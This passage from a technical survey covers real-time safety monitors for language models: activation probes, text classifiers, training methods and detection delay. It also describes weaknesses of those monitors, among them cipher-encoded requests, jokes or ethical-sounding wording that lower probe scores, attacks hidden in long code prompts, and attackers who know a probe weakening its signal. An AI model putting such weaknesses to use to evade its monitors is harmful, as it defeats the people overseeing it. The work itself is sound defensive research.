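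A monitor that reads the model's internal state needs a measurable warning sign. Nozari describes a possible sign for speech, which the monitor finds by comparing the same words at two moments. If "cat" ranks above "dog" at first but below it later, something may be wrong. This method doesn't require labelled errors.

In *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Ruddell (2026) looked for a related signal, an abrupt change in the path that a model's activations take from token to token. Three of the six models he tried could not follow the test reliably. The other three were Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, small models with 3 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One problem was to take 8, double it, subtract 4 and multiply by the number of steps taken so far, which gives 36. A misleading version of the prompt redefined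 "step" to produce 48.

Phi-3 settled on the wrong answer, 48, at token 94, but its activations began to change abruptly at token 37, so a monitor would have had 57 tokens to act. Mistral settled on 48 at token 10 without any such change, and Llama showed no warning sign either.

The 57-token figure comes from a run in which the model always took its most probable token. Chat products commonly pick tokens with some randomness. When Ruddell picked tokens this way in 50 runs of the same problem, the warning appeared in 17 (34%), about 58 tokens ahead. In 31 others, the model settled on an answer without the warning.

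The study is weak evidence even for Phi-3. Ruddell offers the formula for his measure only on request, and he leaves the trade-off between detection and false alarms to future work, so it is unclear how often the same signal appears with correct answers. The model also got the misleading instructions only in the runs that were supposed to go wrong, so the signal may be a reaction to strange instructions. In a sense, the model made no mistake in those runs, since it did what the prompt told it to do.

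Ruddell also argues that a model acquires this signal in pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, and that light retraining afterwards cannot add it. His evidence comes from a second arithmetic problem, where misleading instructions raised the measure 68-fold in Phi-3 but only 1.3-fold in a version of Mistral. Two retrained copies of that Mistral showed no real increase either. However, retraining had cut the measure in one copy from 111 to about 2 with normal instructions and from 144 to about 2 with misleading ones. Light retraining can therefore change the measure greatly, even though the ratio between misleading and normal instructions barely changed here. Ruddell did not retrain Phi-3, and he compared it with a Mistral that had not been trained to follow instructions.

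At most, these results show that warning signs sometimes appear before a model gives a wrong answer. None of the problems involved harmful content. The practical case for monitoring activations depends on probes trained on labelled examples.

### What a probe costs and how well it detects

The strongest argument for probes is their price. In Cunningham and colleagues' example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, a linear probe performs two operations per activation, a multiplication and an addition:

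2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token. A small text classifier with 4 billion parameters therefore performs about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many as the probe. The monitored model in this example has 27 billion parameters and performs about 54 billion operations to produce each token. The text classifier adds about 15% to that, and the probe adds less than 0.001%. The estimate excludes the computation in a language model that grows with the length of the text, so the classifier's actual total is somewhat higher.

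Other researchers get different ratios because they compare different probes with different classifiers. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes are more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than the Gemini models they used as classifiers. All these estimates leave out the cost of computing the activations. That is fair for the company running the model, which computes them anyway, but an outsider with only the text would need to run a copy of the model to get them.

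A monitor that uses little compute is useful only if it catches enough cases. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* studies how well probes detect conversations where a model's words or actions could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice, which is a broader category than harmful output. The researchers trained the probes on artificial conversations and tested them on six other collections, including medical dialogues and attempts to provoke a model into bad behaviour. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, about the same as that of medium-sized language models used as monitors. At a 1% false alarm rate, however, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model 55%. The researchers concluded that neither should be used alone where false alarms directly affect users.

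Probes do better against language-model classifiers in some subjects than in others. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) compared a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B with a language model they fine-tuned to classify text. They scored both with a version of AUROC that covers only false alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, and weights the range from 0.1% to 1% equally with the range from 1% to 10%.

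| Subject | Probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 82.2% | 82.4% |
| Chemical weapons | 76.3% | 66.4% |
| High-stakes conversations in general | 66.5% | 74.0% |

The last row uses the same six collections as the earlier high-stakes study, and the text classifier performs better in both studies. He and colleagues suspect that vaguer labels and shorter conversations put their type of probe at a disadvantage there. The high-stakes examples averaged about 300 tokens, while the weapons examples averaged about 3,000.

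Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological and similar weapons. They set each monitor's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It beat the smaller of two text classifiers and nearly matched the larger one, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which matters to biologists and chemists who use the model for work.

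### Why probes and text classifiers work well together

Some of a probe's mistakes look crude. In the high-stakes study, the researchers wrote tricky prompts and found that the probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not when they removed the word "emergency". The probe could also score a request too low. Jokes sometimes lowered the score of a serious request, ethical-sounding language could hide an unethical one (as in "responsible money laundering"), and a request for help harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a holiday itinerary. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones.

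A text classifier also makes mistakes, but if they differ from those of a monitor that reads the model's internal state, a company can catch more harmful exchanges by using both. Suppose each monitor misses 10 of 100 harmful exchanges. If they miss the same 10, the second monitor adds nothing, but if their misses are independent, only about 1 exchange gets past both. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a well-disguised request is likely to be hard for any monitor to catch.

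Cunningham and colleagues averaged the two monitors' scores and set a new threshold at the same 0.1% refusal rate. This avoids adding up the two monitors' false alarms, which would happen if either could raise the alarm alone. The combination of the probe and the larger text classifier let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. It also did better than a combination of the two text classifiers, which takes more compute to run. The researchers chose the weights for each average using the same exchanges they reported results on, so all the combinations look a little better than they are. This probably matters little for the combination with the probe, because weighting its two scores equally worked almost as well.

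To see why the combination helped, they ranked the attacks by each monitor's suspicion score and compared the rankings. The probe's ranking matched the larger text classifier's less closely than the two text classifiers' rankings matched each other. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* also reports gains from combining probes with language models, even when the language model alone did worse than the probe.

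The difference in Cunningham and colleagues' rankings is surprising at first, because the monitors learned from similar material, and the probe's training labels even came from a text classifier. Activations may contain information that is hard to recover from the text, or a linear probe may fail in different ways because it is much simpler than a language model. The experiment does not separate these explanations, since the probe differed from the classifiers in both respects, but a company that just wants fewer missed attacks doesn't need to know which is right.

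### Which activations to use

A company that uses a probe must also choose which of the model's activations to feed into it. The simplest choice is to use one layer. Kramár and colleagues took a layer from the middle of the model, and the high-stakes study used layer 31 of 80, chosen after comparing several. Cunningham and colleagues gave their probe every layer, and each time they tried fewer, more attacks got through.

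Using all layers means the company doesn't have to find the best one, whose position varies widely between models. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a factual question wrongly. The best layer was 9% of the way through GPT-2 Small and 85% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B. But in their study, combining layers improved AUROC by less than one percentage point, so the large benefit Cunningham and colleagues found may not carry over to other tasks.

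A monitor can also read from different points within a layer. A typical layer has two main parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's numbers separately. Each part adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which passes to the next layer. Most earlier work on probes used the residual stream.

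He and colleagues found that probes worked better on the separate outputs of the attention and MLP layers than on the residual stream. For chemical weapons, probes on MLP outputs beat probes on the residual stream by 12 percentage points in Llama, 6.6 in Qwen and 10.9 in Gemma, on the score that emphasises low false alarm rates. The gains were smaller for biological weapons. Attention outputs were best in Llama and Gemma, beating the residual stream by 1.5 and 2.4 points, and MLP outputs were best in Qwen, beating it by 3.6 points.

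This may be because the running total mixes both outputs with everything from earlier layers, which makes it harder for a linear probe to pick out one contribution. The best choice varied with the subject and the model, so a company would need to test the options for each combination. Testing takes little compute because each probe is so small.

### Harm in disguised text

Text classifiers have trouble with encoded text. An attacker can fine-tune a model to read and write a cipher, then send it a harmful request that looks like gibberish to anyone else. A text classifier that cannot decode the cipher has little evidence of harm. But the model has to recover the request's meaning to answer it, and a probe might detect that meaning in the model's activations.

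He and colleagues tested this with five ciphers, including one that swapped neighbouring letters, one that replaced each letter with a number, and one that substituted letters at random according to a fixed key. They trained a probe on the ordinary model with ordinary text and used it throughout without retraining. Before the model had learned the ciphers, the probe's AUROC was about 60%, not far from the 50% that guessing would give. After they fine-tuned the model to read the ciphers, the AUROC rose as high as 98.85%, compared with 99.90% on plain text.

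This is the best evidence that probes can detect something not visible on the surface of the text. It also shows their limits, because the probe helped little until the model could understand the cipher. Conflict monitoring in people similarly depends on how well speech production works. The probe's dependence on the model's understanding is less worrying for a safety monitor than it sounds, because a model that cannot read a request is unlikely to give a dangerous answer to it.

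The attackers in this test disguised the text without trying to change how the model represented harm. He et al. acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the probe might find ways to weaken its signal.

### When a simpler signal does better

Roy and colleagues' study of factual errors gives reason to doubt that activations always reveal more. They asked seven models 500 trivia questions and trained probes to separate the questions a model got wrong from those it got right. For comparison, they calculated each model's confidence by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in its answer and adjusting for length. The table gives the AUROC for each method.

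| Model | Parameters | Probe | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence did better than the probe in five of the seven models, and the probe was slightly ahead in the two smallest. The paper's abstract reports a gap of 0.157 for Pythia-6.9B, but the scores in its table differ by only 0.101. Even with the smaller gap, training a probe is hardly worth the work, since the model already produces the probabilities used to measure confidence.

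Confidence is also the closest measure here to the conflict signal in speech. It is low when the model spreads its probability over several candidates, and calculating it requires no labelled errors. The result is therefore some evidence against the idea that labels give probes an advantage. But it is weak evidence about harmful content, because uncertainty is a natural sign that a model is about to get a fact wrong, while a model can write dangerous instructions with great confidence. The study also tested only small models, of at most 7 billion parameters, on a single set of short questions. Probes trained on more data for larger models might do better.

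Roy and colleagues think the probe's real advantage is timing, because it can give a score before the model has written anything. In two of the seven models, the probe was significantly better at that point than four tokens into the answer. Only one of those results remained significant after the usual correction for running several tests, and the AUROC in that case was a modest 0.663. The probe's timing advantage over confidence may also be smaller than it looks. Roy and colleagues calculated confidence from the complete answer, but the computation that produces the activations before the first token also produces the probabilities for that token, so a rough measure of confidence is available at the same time.

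They then tried to use the probes to correct the errors, with a technique called steering. They took the difference between a model's average activations for right and wrong answers and added positive and negative multiples of it to the activations just before the first token of the answer. They tried six strengths in each of the seven models, and none corrected a wrong answer.

Roy and colleagues offer two explanations. The probe may have picked up something that accompanies errors without causing them, or changing the activations at one point may be too crude. A simpler explanation in many cases may be that the model never learned the answer. Pythia-160M got fewer than 10% of the questions right, and shifting its activations towards correctness in general could not supply the missing facts. People with aphasia show the same gap between detection and correction when they reject a word they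 have just said but cannot find the right one.

The failure of steering matters little for a monitor that only has to stop a response, because stopping it doesn't require knowing what the model should have written. The failure matters more if a company wants the model to continue with a better answer, and in that case Roy and colleagues suggest using the probe's warning to make the model decline the question or look up the fact before it answers.

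## Training a monitor to judge an unfinished response

Monitors usually learn from labels on complete exchanges, but a mid-generation monitor has to give a score after every token. Much of the work on training these monitors addresses this mismatch.

### One label for many prefixes

Suppose the training data for the detective-novel chatbot contain two responses to the same prompt that share their first 60 tokens, a harmless opening about the village and the inspector. One response then names the murderer and is labeled 1, for harmful, while the other discusses the author's prose and is labeled 0. The simplest way to train a probe is to copy each response's label onto all of its tokens. The probe then gets the shared opening twice, with identical activations but opposite labels.

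Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log *p* for a token labelled harmful and −log(1 − *p*) for a token labelled harmless, where *p* is the probe's score. For each token in the shared opening, the two responses together contribute

loss = −log *p* − log(1 − *p*)

The loss is 2.41 at a score of either 0.1 or 0.9, and reaches its minimum of 1.39 at 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues use this case to explain that ordinary training fails here because it pushes the score towards 0.5 on text that contains nothing harmful.

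If three of every four training responses with a given opening turned harmful, the best score for that opening would be 0.75. The probe learns how often such openings lead to harm in the training data, which makes sense if the aim is to predict harm before it appears. But training data contains a far larger share of harmful exchanges than real traffic does, so the scores would be much too high for ordinary users.

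*Safe responses matter* (2026), which concerns models that accept images as well as text, treats the mismatch as a case of multiple-instance learning, where a label applies to a bag of items and the labels of the individual items are unknown. A harmful response is a bag with enough harmful tokens in it, but its label does not identify them. The label "harmless" is more informative because it holds for every token in the response. A good training method should therefore rely more on the "harmless" label than on the "harmful" one.

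### How the Constitutional Classifiers++ probe is built

Cunningham and colleagues' probe starts from the usual linear score, *w* · *x* + *b*, without the squeezing function. This raw score is written *z*ₜ for token *t*. A raw score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, −4 to about 0.02, and 3 to about 0.95.

During training, the probe averages each raw score with those of the 15 tokens before it:

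*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

The smoothing step averages each token's score with the scores of the 15 tokens before it, so several tokens have to score high before the average is high. If one odd token scores 10 and the 15 before it each score −4, the raw score at that token corresponds to near certainty of harm, but the average is −3.1, or a probability of about 0.04.

The main change is to the loss. Cunningham and colleagues still compare every token's score with the label of the complete exchange, but they give more weight to the tokens with the highest scores:

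loss = Σ ωₜ · CE(*y*, σ(*z̄*ₜ)), with ωₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(*z̄*ₛ/τ)

CE is the cross-entropy loss, *y* is the label, and the sum in the denominator runs over all positions *s* in the exchange, so the weights add up to 1. This way of turning scores into weights is called a softmax. The temperature τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weights concentrate on high scores.

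The table works through a harmful response, cut down to four positions with invented scores.

| Position | Smoothed score | Loss at this position | Equal weight | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village described | −4 | 4.02 | 0.25 | 0.0007 |
| Inspector described | −4 | 4.02 | 0.25 | 0.0007 |
| Twist introduced | 2 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Murderer named | 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Weighted total | | | 2.05 | 0.07 |

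With equal weights, the two harmless positions account for 98% of the loss, so training would mostly raise the probe's scores for descriptions of villages. Softmax weighting makes those two positions contribute almost nothing to the loss, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty.

The same formula heavily penalizes false alarms in a harmless response. If three positions score −4 and one scores 3, the high-scoring position gets 99.7% of the weight and the loss is 3.04, compared with 0.78 under equal weights. That suits a monitor that can end a response because of one high score.

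The weights also resolve the contradiction over the shared opening. In a harmless response that scores −4 throughout, each of the four positions has a weight of 0.25, about 375 times the weight of the same opening in the harmful response, so the probe learns about the opening almost entirely from the harmless response. Weighting tokens by confidence in either direction would not work, because a confident "harmless" score on the opening would count heavily against a response labelled harmful.

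When the probe runs on live traffic, a moving average replaces the 16-token mean:

*m*ₜ = γ*z*ₜ + (1 − γ)*m*ₜ₋₁

The number γ sets how much the newest token counts. He and colleagues, using the same technique, set it to 0.1. For the moving average, the system stores only the previous average, whereas a sliding mean requires the last 16 scores. Cunningham and colleagues did not try the moving average during training because the sliding mean already worked well. Both kinds of average delay the alarm somewhat, since high scores take time to outweigh the low ones before them.

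### What each part contributes

Cunningham and colleagues tested smoothing and weighting by training versions of the probe without one or both and running each version on recorded attacks. The version with neither let the most attacks through. Adding either one helped, and the full probe did best. A window of around 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones.

They also tried a loss based on the highest score so far. This closely matches live use, because once the monitor stops a response, it stays stopped. However, only the highest-scoring position then affects the weights at each training step, which can make training difficult. Sharma and colleagues had addressed this in the first Constitutional Classifiers by starting with the ordinary loss and gradually shifting to the running maximum. Both versions did worse than the softmax-weighted loss with smoothing.

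Another company, Ant Group, tested the weighting in its *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026). Its researchers trained several probes on the same model, Ling-3.0-flash, with the same data and architecture, and changed only the training method. The average AUROC for separating harmful tokens from harmless ones, over three test collections, was 0.923 with equal weights and 0.948 with their reproduction of Cunningham and colleagues' loss. The probes were not linear, so the benefit of the weighting does not seem to depend on using a linear probe.

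The Ant Group researchers also saw a risk that the softmax could put most of the weight on tokens that score high by accident, because the scores are close to random at the start of training. They therefore kept the weights nearly equal until the scores had spread out. This raised the AUROC for tokens only from 0.9478 to 0.9481. On complete responses, it raised the average F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.865 to 0.873. The risk is plausible, but it had little effect in this experiment.

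Smoothing has a drawback when the harmful answer is very short. If a reader asks who the murderer is and the chatbot replies with a name, the response may be only two tokens long. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a small text classifier that scores every token, and warns that rules based on window averages or long runs of high scores can miss such answers. Benchmarks hardly reveal the problem because they contain few harmful responses this short. The paper's English classifier raises an alarm if a single token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row each score at least 0.70. This rule still filters out most isolated spikes, though a single very confident mistake triggers an alarm.

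### Short harmful passages in long texts

Some probes combine all the token scores into a single score for the complete text. This works on short texts and can fail badly on long ones. Suppose harmless tokens score −1, harmful tokens score 5, and anything above 0 raises an alarm:

| Text | Mean of all tokens | Highest token | Highest 10-token mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, 20 of them harmful in a row | 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
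| 10,000 tokens, 20 of them harmful in a row | −0.99 | 5 | 5 |
| 10,000 harmless tokens, one of which scores 5 by mistake | −1.00 | 5 | −0.4 |

The mean score detects the passage in the short text, but in the long text it is almost the same as for harmless material. The highest single score detects the passage at any length but also raises a false alarm for the one mistaken token. The highest 10-token mean classifies all three cases correctly.

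Kramár and colleagues found the same pattern in prompts to Gemini. They trained their probes only on short prompts, then hid requests for help with cyberattacks among large amounts of computer code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. A probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of these requests.

An attention probe, which learns to weight some tokens more than others, missed 88%. The extra weight is not enough when the text is long. If each harmful token counts 150 times as much as a harmless one, 20 harmful tokens make up 97% of the total weight in a 100-token text but only 0.3% in a million-token text.

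Kramár and colleagues proposed two replacements. MultiMax takes the highest score instead of an average:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (*v*ₕ · *y*ⱼ)

Here *y*ⱼ is the output of a small neural network on the activations at token *j*, and each *v*ₕ is a separate list of learned weights, called a head. The probe takes each head's highest score across all tokens and adds these maximums together, so adding harmless text cannot dilute the result.

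Their other design, the maximum of rolling means, computes a weighted average over every stretch of 10 consecutive tokens and uses the highest average as the score.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarm rate on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |

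MultiMax caught nearly everything but had by far the most false alarms, as the toy example suggests. A version with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts, so performance depends on the details of the design. The rolling-mean probe caught slightly less but had far fewer false alarms, and the researchers chose it for their further experiments.

The last row shows that an ordinary attention probe can also handle long prompts if it trains on them. But this made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for such long texts do not fit in the chips' memory. The new designs get most of the benefit when trained on short examples alone. Kramár and colleagues also searched through about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best versions. Both designs they picked use maximums much as MultiMax does.

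A monitor that stops a response at the first high score is already taking a maximum, so it avoids the worst of the dilution. It matters more that such a monitor is trained the way it will run. Kramár and colleagues took a linear probe trained on averages over complete prompts and ran it with a moving average, raising an alarm based on the highest value. It missed only 1.7% of the long attacks but flagged 14% of the long harmless prompts. Cunningham and colleagues' probe should have less of this problem because it is trained with a smoothed score similar to the one it uses live.

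The rolling-means design does not always perform best. When He and colleagues tested it on exchanges about biological weapons, it did worse than Cunningham and colleagues' probe on Llama and Qwen and slightly better on Gemma.

### False alarms on technical words

Maximums and softmax weights both let a few high-scoring tokens determine the result. He and colleagues argue that this is why probes flag technical vocabulary. Nearly every harmful exchange about biological weapons mentions pathogens, so a probe can achieve a low loss on those exchanges by giving pathogen names high scores, but biologists and novelists use those names too. In one of their examples, a writer asks whether "Neo-Ebola" sounds too derivative for a made-up disease in a science-fiction novel, and the probe built with Cunningham and colleagues' method flags the question.

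Cunningham and colleagues included many harmless examples from biology, which should have taught the probe that the names alone mean little, but it still raised false alarms. In April 2026, He and colleagues pointed this out and proposed changing the loss instead of adding more such examples.

Their method keeps the 16-token averages. It then takes the eight highest averages in the exchange, averages those, and compares the result with the label:

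*z*(exchange) = (1/8) × (sum of the eight highest *z̄*ₜ)

The loss is low only when the eight highest-scoring windows together score well above zero for a harmful exchange, or well below zero for a harmless one. The opening of a harmful response affects the loss only if it is among those eight, so this approach also avoids the problem with copied labels.

He et al. add a penalty for uneven scores, equal to 0.01 times the variance of the window scores, with high-scoring windows counting more. They apply it only to harmless exchanges, where a sudden jump in the score is likely to be a reaction to a word. In a harmful exchange, the evidence may be scattered, for example in a request at the start and instructions much later, and applying the penalty there made detection worse.

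A single extreme token can satisfy the requirement that eight windows agree. Each window starts one token after the previous one, so a token belongs to 16 windows and can raise all eight of the highest averages by itself. The variance penalty acts against such spikes more directly but contributed less. On the biology tests with Llama, the version of AUROC that emphasises low false alarm rates rose from 65.4% to 78.8% with the eight-window rule, and to 82.2% with the penalty as well. Some of the benefit may come from making one prediction per exchange during training, rather than from agreement between separate passages.

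The paper's headline result is that the method improves the detection rate by 35.55% "relative to strong streaming baselines" at a false alarm rate of 1%. This probably means percentage points rather than a proportional increase. Starting from a detection rate of 50%, the first would give about 86% and the second about 68%. He and colleagues show the detection rates only in a chart, but in the same sentence they report a gain of 16.80% in the other measure, which is exactly the difference between 82.15% and 65.35%. A proportional increase would have been about 26%.

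The improvement was largest where the vocabulary explanation predicts. In a biology test whose harmless examples were ordinary chatbot conversations, the new method beat Cunningham and colleagues' probe by 7 points on Qwen. The lead was about 32 points in a second biology test, where the harmless conversations were also about biology.

The new method gained less in a more direct test of reliance on keywords. The researchers took 64 alarming biological terms and had a language model put them into innocent requests, such as crossword clues and corrections of typing errors. Every probe did worse on these 448 prompts than on the other biology tests. The new method beat Cunningham and colleagues' method by 1.5 percentage points of ordinary AUROC on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen, but another probe beat the new method on both models. The text classifier's performance fell by a similar amount, so probes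 are not the only monitors that rely on keywords.

The method also fails on long professional conversations full of technical terms and on questions about winning a computer game in which the player spreads a plague. The suspicious vocabulary runs through the entire text, so requiring more windows does not help. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes false alarms on sensitive but harmless content partly to the monitor not having the rest of the response. Changing the loss cannot supply that missing text.

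### Labelling the point where harm begins

The methods so far work around the lack of labels for individual tokens, but an alternative is to create those labels. If the shared opening is labelled harmless in both responses, the labels no longer contradict each other and the monitor can be trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

Li and colleagues labelled FineHarm using a simple rule for which words in a harmful sentence count as harmful. *Kelp* (2025) notes that their monitor depends on such detailed labels. The Ant Group researchers inspected FineHarm by hand and found many of the labels unreliable. They also doubt that a single token has a stable label, since harm often arises from how words combine. For their own test collection, they therefore labelled growing prefixes of each response, adding one sentence at a time, and recorded the first harmful prefix. *SentGuard* (2026) also uses sentences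 for both training labels and live checks, because sentence fragments can be hard to interpret.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the team behind the Qwen models, describes an automatic method for finding where harm begins in a response. For each token in a harmful response, the researchers have a language model write several continuations from that point, and a classifier judges each completed response. Harm begins at the first token from which at least 85% of the continuations are harmful, provided that a language model acting as a judge agrees. The judge is necessary because some models will write something harmful after almost any opening. The researchers label that token and every later one as harmful. The method takes a lot of computation, since labelling one 300-token response with 10 continuations per token means generating 3,000 continuations.

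Lenin and colleagues avoid this problem by writing the harmless and harmful parts of a response separately and joining them, so they know the boundary in advance. They label every token before the boundary 0 and every token after it 1. Tokens within 16 positions of the boundary count three to five times as much in the loss, because they determine when the alarm goes off.

They adopted this method after finding that 98% of the 144,721 harmful responses in their original training data were harmful from the first token. Labels for individual tokens add little to such data, and a classifier can do well on it by judging the prompt and ignoring the response. To test for this, they paired a safe and a harmful response to the same prompt. Their classifier got both right in only 13.9% of the pairs. A probe can take the same shortcut, because the activations it reads during the response also carry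 information about the prompt.

To fix this, the researchers first tried relabelling 19,033 borderline responses as safe. This halved the false alarm rate but lowered the detection rate by 17 percentage points, apparently because the classifier began to treat entire topics as safe. They then generated a safe and a harmful response for each prompt, but used different language models for the two. Accuracy on the pairs rose to 88%, while the average F1 on ordinary benchmarks rose by only 0.16 on a scale of 100. The researchers suspect that the classifier had partly learned to recognise each model's writing style.

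In the final version, the same model writes both responses, and about half of the harmful ones begin harmlessly. Lenin and colleagues trained a copy of the classifier on 106,043 such responses and averaged its weights with those of the original. This raised the average F1 on six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6 and cut false alarms from 1,465 to 912. The true improvement is probably smaller because the researchers designed the new examples partly around the classifier's mistakes on those benchmarks, although they screened out copies and near-copies of the test items.

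A label based on continuations marks the point where harm has become likely, while a constructed boundary marks the point where harm has started. A monitor trained on continuation-based labels can warn earlier, but it will also stop some responses that would have stayed harmless.

### Rules over many small concepts

Another approach is to stop training a monitor on harm as such. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, train a detector for 23 simpler concepts and combine them with logical rules. The concepts, which they call cognitive elements, include making a threat, building trust, taxation, and telling someone to click on something. Their rule for phishing, the writing of messages that trick people into giving up information, is roughly:

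creating content AND (telling someone to click OR telling someone to provide something OR personal information)

To train the detector, the researchers collect a few hundred short texts that express each concept. They ask the monitored model to revise each text while thinking about the concept, and record its activations on the tokens it writes. Since each text is about one concept throughout, giving all its tokens the same label causes far fewer labeling errors than doing so for a harmful response.

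During live use, a small neural network estimates which concepts are present at each token. A concept counts as present once it has appeared anywhere in a chosen window, which in the experiments is usually the entire conversation. The alarm goes off as soon as the concepts seen so far satisfy a rule, so a harmless opening that involves only one of the required concepts doesn't trigger it. When an alarm occurs, the operator can see which concepts and tokens caused it. The operator can change a rule without retraining, as long as the network already detects the concepts in the new rule.

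Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content and romance scams. For each kind, they had 500 harmless conversations on closely related topics. With Mistral-7B, GAVEL's average AUROC was 0.99, compared with 0.97 for a classifier that also used activations but learned the nine kinds of misuse directly. The difference in false alarms was larger. For phishing, the direct classifier flagged 35% of the related harmless conversations, while GAVEL flagged almost none. GAVEL's detector increased Mistral's time per token by about 0.6%.

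These results come from favourable conditions. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, and the researchers wrote the rules with the nine kinds of misuse in mind. When they ran GAVEL on conversations from two existing collections, the false alarm rate was 0.8% for one and 8.8% for the other. At the higher rate, a company would interrupt about one ordinary conversation in eleven.

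The rules themselves may explain some false alarms. A chatbot satisfies the phishing rule if it writes an invitation to a village fête and adds "click here to reserve a place". When the window covers the entire conversation, concepts from unrelated parts can also combine to set off an alarm. A shorter window would prevent some of this, but could miss a scam that builds trust over many messages before asking for money.

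## How early the alarm comes and what it can still prevent

Even a well-trained monitor usually needs some harmful text before its score passes the threshold, and the model keeps generating text in the meantime. How much harmful text gets out depends on how long that takes and on what the system does when the alarm goes off.

### Delay in tokens and in seconds

Detection delay is the number of tokens, or the time, between the start of harmful content and the alarm. In the detective-novel example, the sentence about the twist starts at token 61 and the murderer's name is token 70. If the publisher streams every token immediately, the alarm has to come within the first nine harmful tokens to keep the name from the reader. An alarm with a delay of 15 tokens would be useless here, but it would prevent most of the harm in a 500-token set of instructions.

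Counting a delay in tokens shows how much text gets out, but its length in seconds matters when something else, such as a second check, has to happen in the meantime. That length depends on the model's speed. Timings in *Predict, Don't React* imply that Llama 3 took about 10 milliseconds per token in its 8-billion-parameter version and about 100 in its 70-billion-parameter version. At those speeds, a delay of 14 tokens lasts about 0.14 seconds for the small model and 1.4 seconds for the large one.

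Separately, the monitor needs computing time to score each token once it exists, and this time is the same for harmless text. The text classifiers in that study took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. When run alongside the smaller Llama, the slowest classifier finished just before the next token was due. A 50-millisecond check would fall behind, and five more tokens would go out while it ran unless the system held them back.

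*AERIC* (2026) compares the computing time of several monitors on 63 harmful prompts, with answers of up to 64 tokens from Qwen3-8B. A probe added 2.34% to the mean response time. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard, a text classifier with 4 billion parameters that processes each new token once, added 79%. Two ordinary text classifiers, which had to reread the growing response every eight tokens, added 159% and 217%. *Stop Early, Spend Less* (Shu, Li and Xue, 2026) reports that a probe on a single middle layer takes less than a millisecond per token. Even a probe this fast can raise the alarm 30 tokens late if its score rises slowly once the harm begins.

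### How smoothing delays the alarm

Smoothing is one reason for a slow rise. Suppose a probe gives every harmless token a raw score of −4 and every harmful token +4, and the alarm goes off when the moving average reaches +2. If γ is the weight on the newest token, the average after *n* harmful tokens is

*m* = 4 − 8(1 − γ)ⁿ

With a weight of 0.5, the average rises from −4 to 0 at the first harmful token and to 2 at the second, which triggers the alarm. With a weight of 0.1, it rises only to −3.2 and then −2.5 over the same two tokens. It reaches 1.97 at the thirteenth token and 2.17 at the fourteenth, which triggers the alarm.

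The table also includes a weight of 0.3 and the 16-token mean that Cunningham and colleagues used in training. It gives the highest value each average reaches when one or two harmless tokens mistakenly score +4.

| Smoothing | Alarm comes at harmful token | Peak after a one-token spike | Peak after a two-token spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 (false alarm) |
| Weight 0.3 | 4 | −1.6 | 0.1 |
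| Weight 0.1 | 14 | −3.2 | −2.5 |
| Mean of 16 tokens | 12 | −3.5 | −3.0 |

In the chatbot's response, a weight of 0.1 raises the alarm at token 74, four tokens after the name. A weight of 0.5 raises it at token 62, well before the name, but then two odd tokens in a row can stop a harmless response. A weight of 0.3, which the AERIC monitor uses, looks best here only because no harmless spike in the example lasts longer than two tokens. Four consecutive technical terms that each scored +4 would trigger a false alarm at that weight. The right weight therefore depends on how long harmless spikes last in real traffic and how quickly the harm is done.

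### Sequential testing

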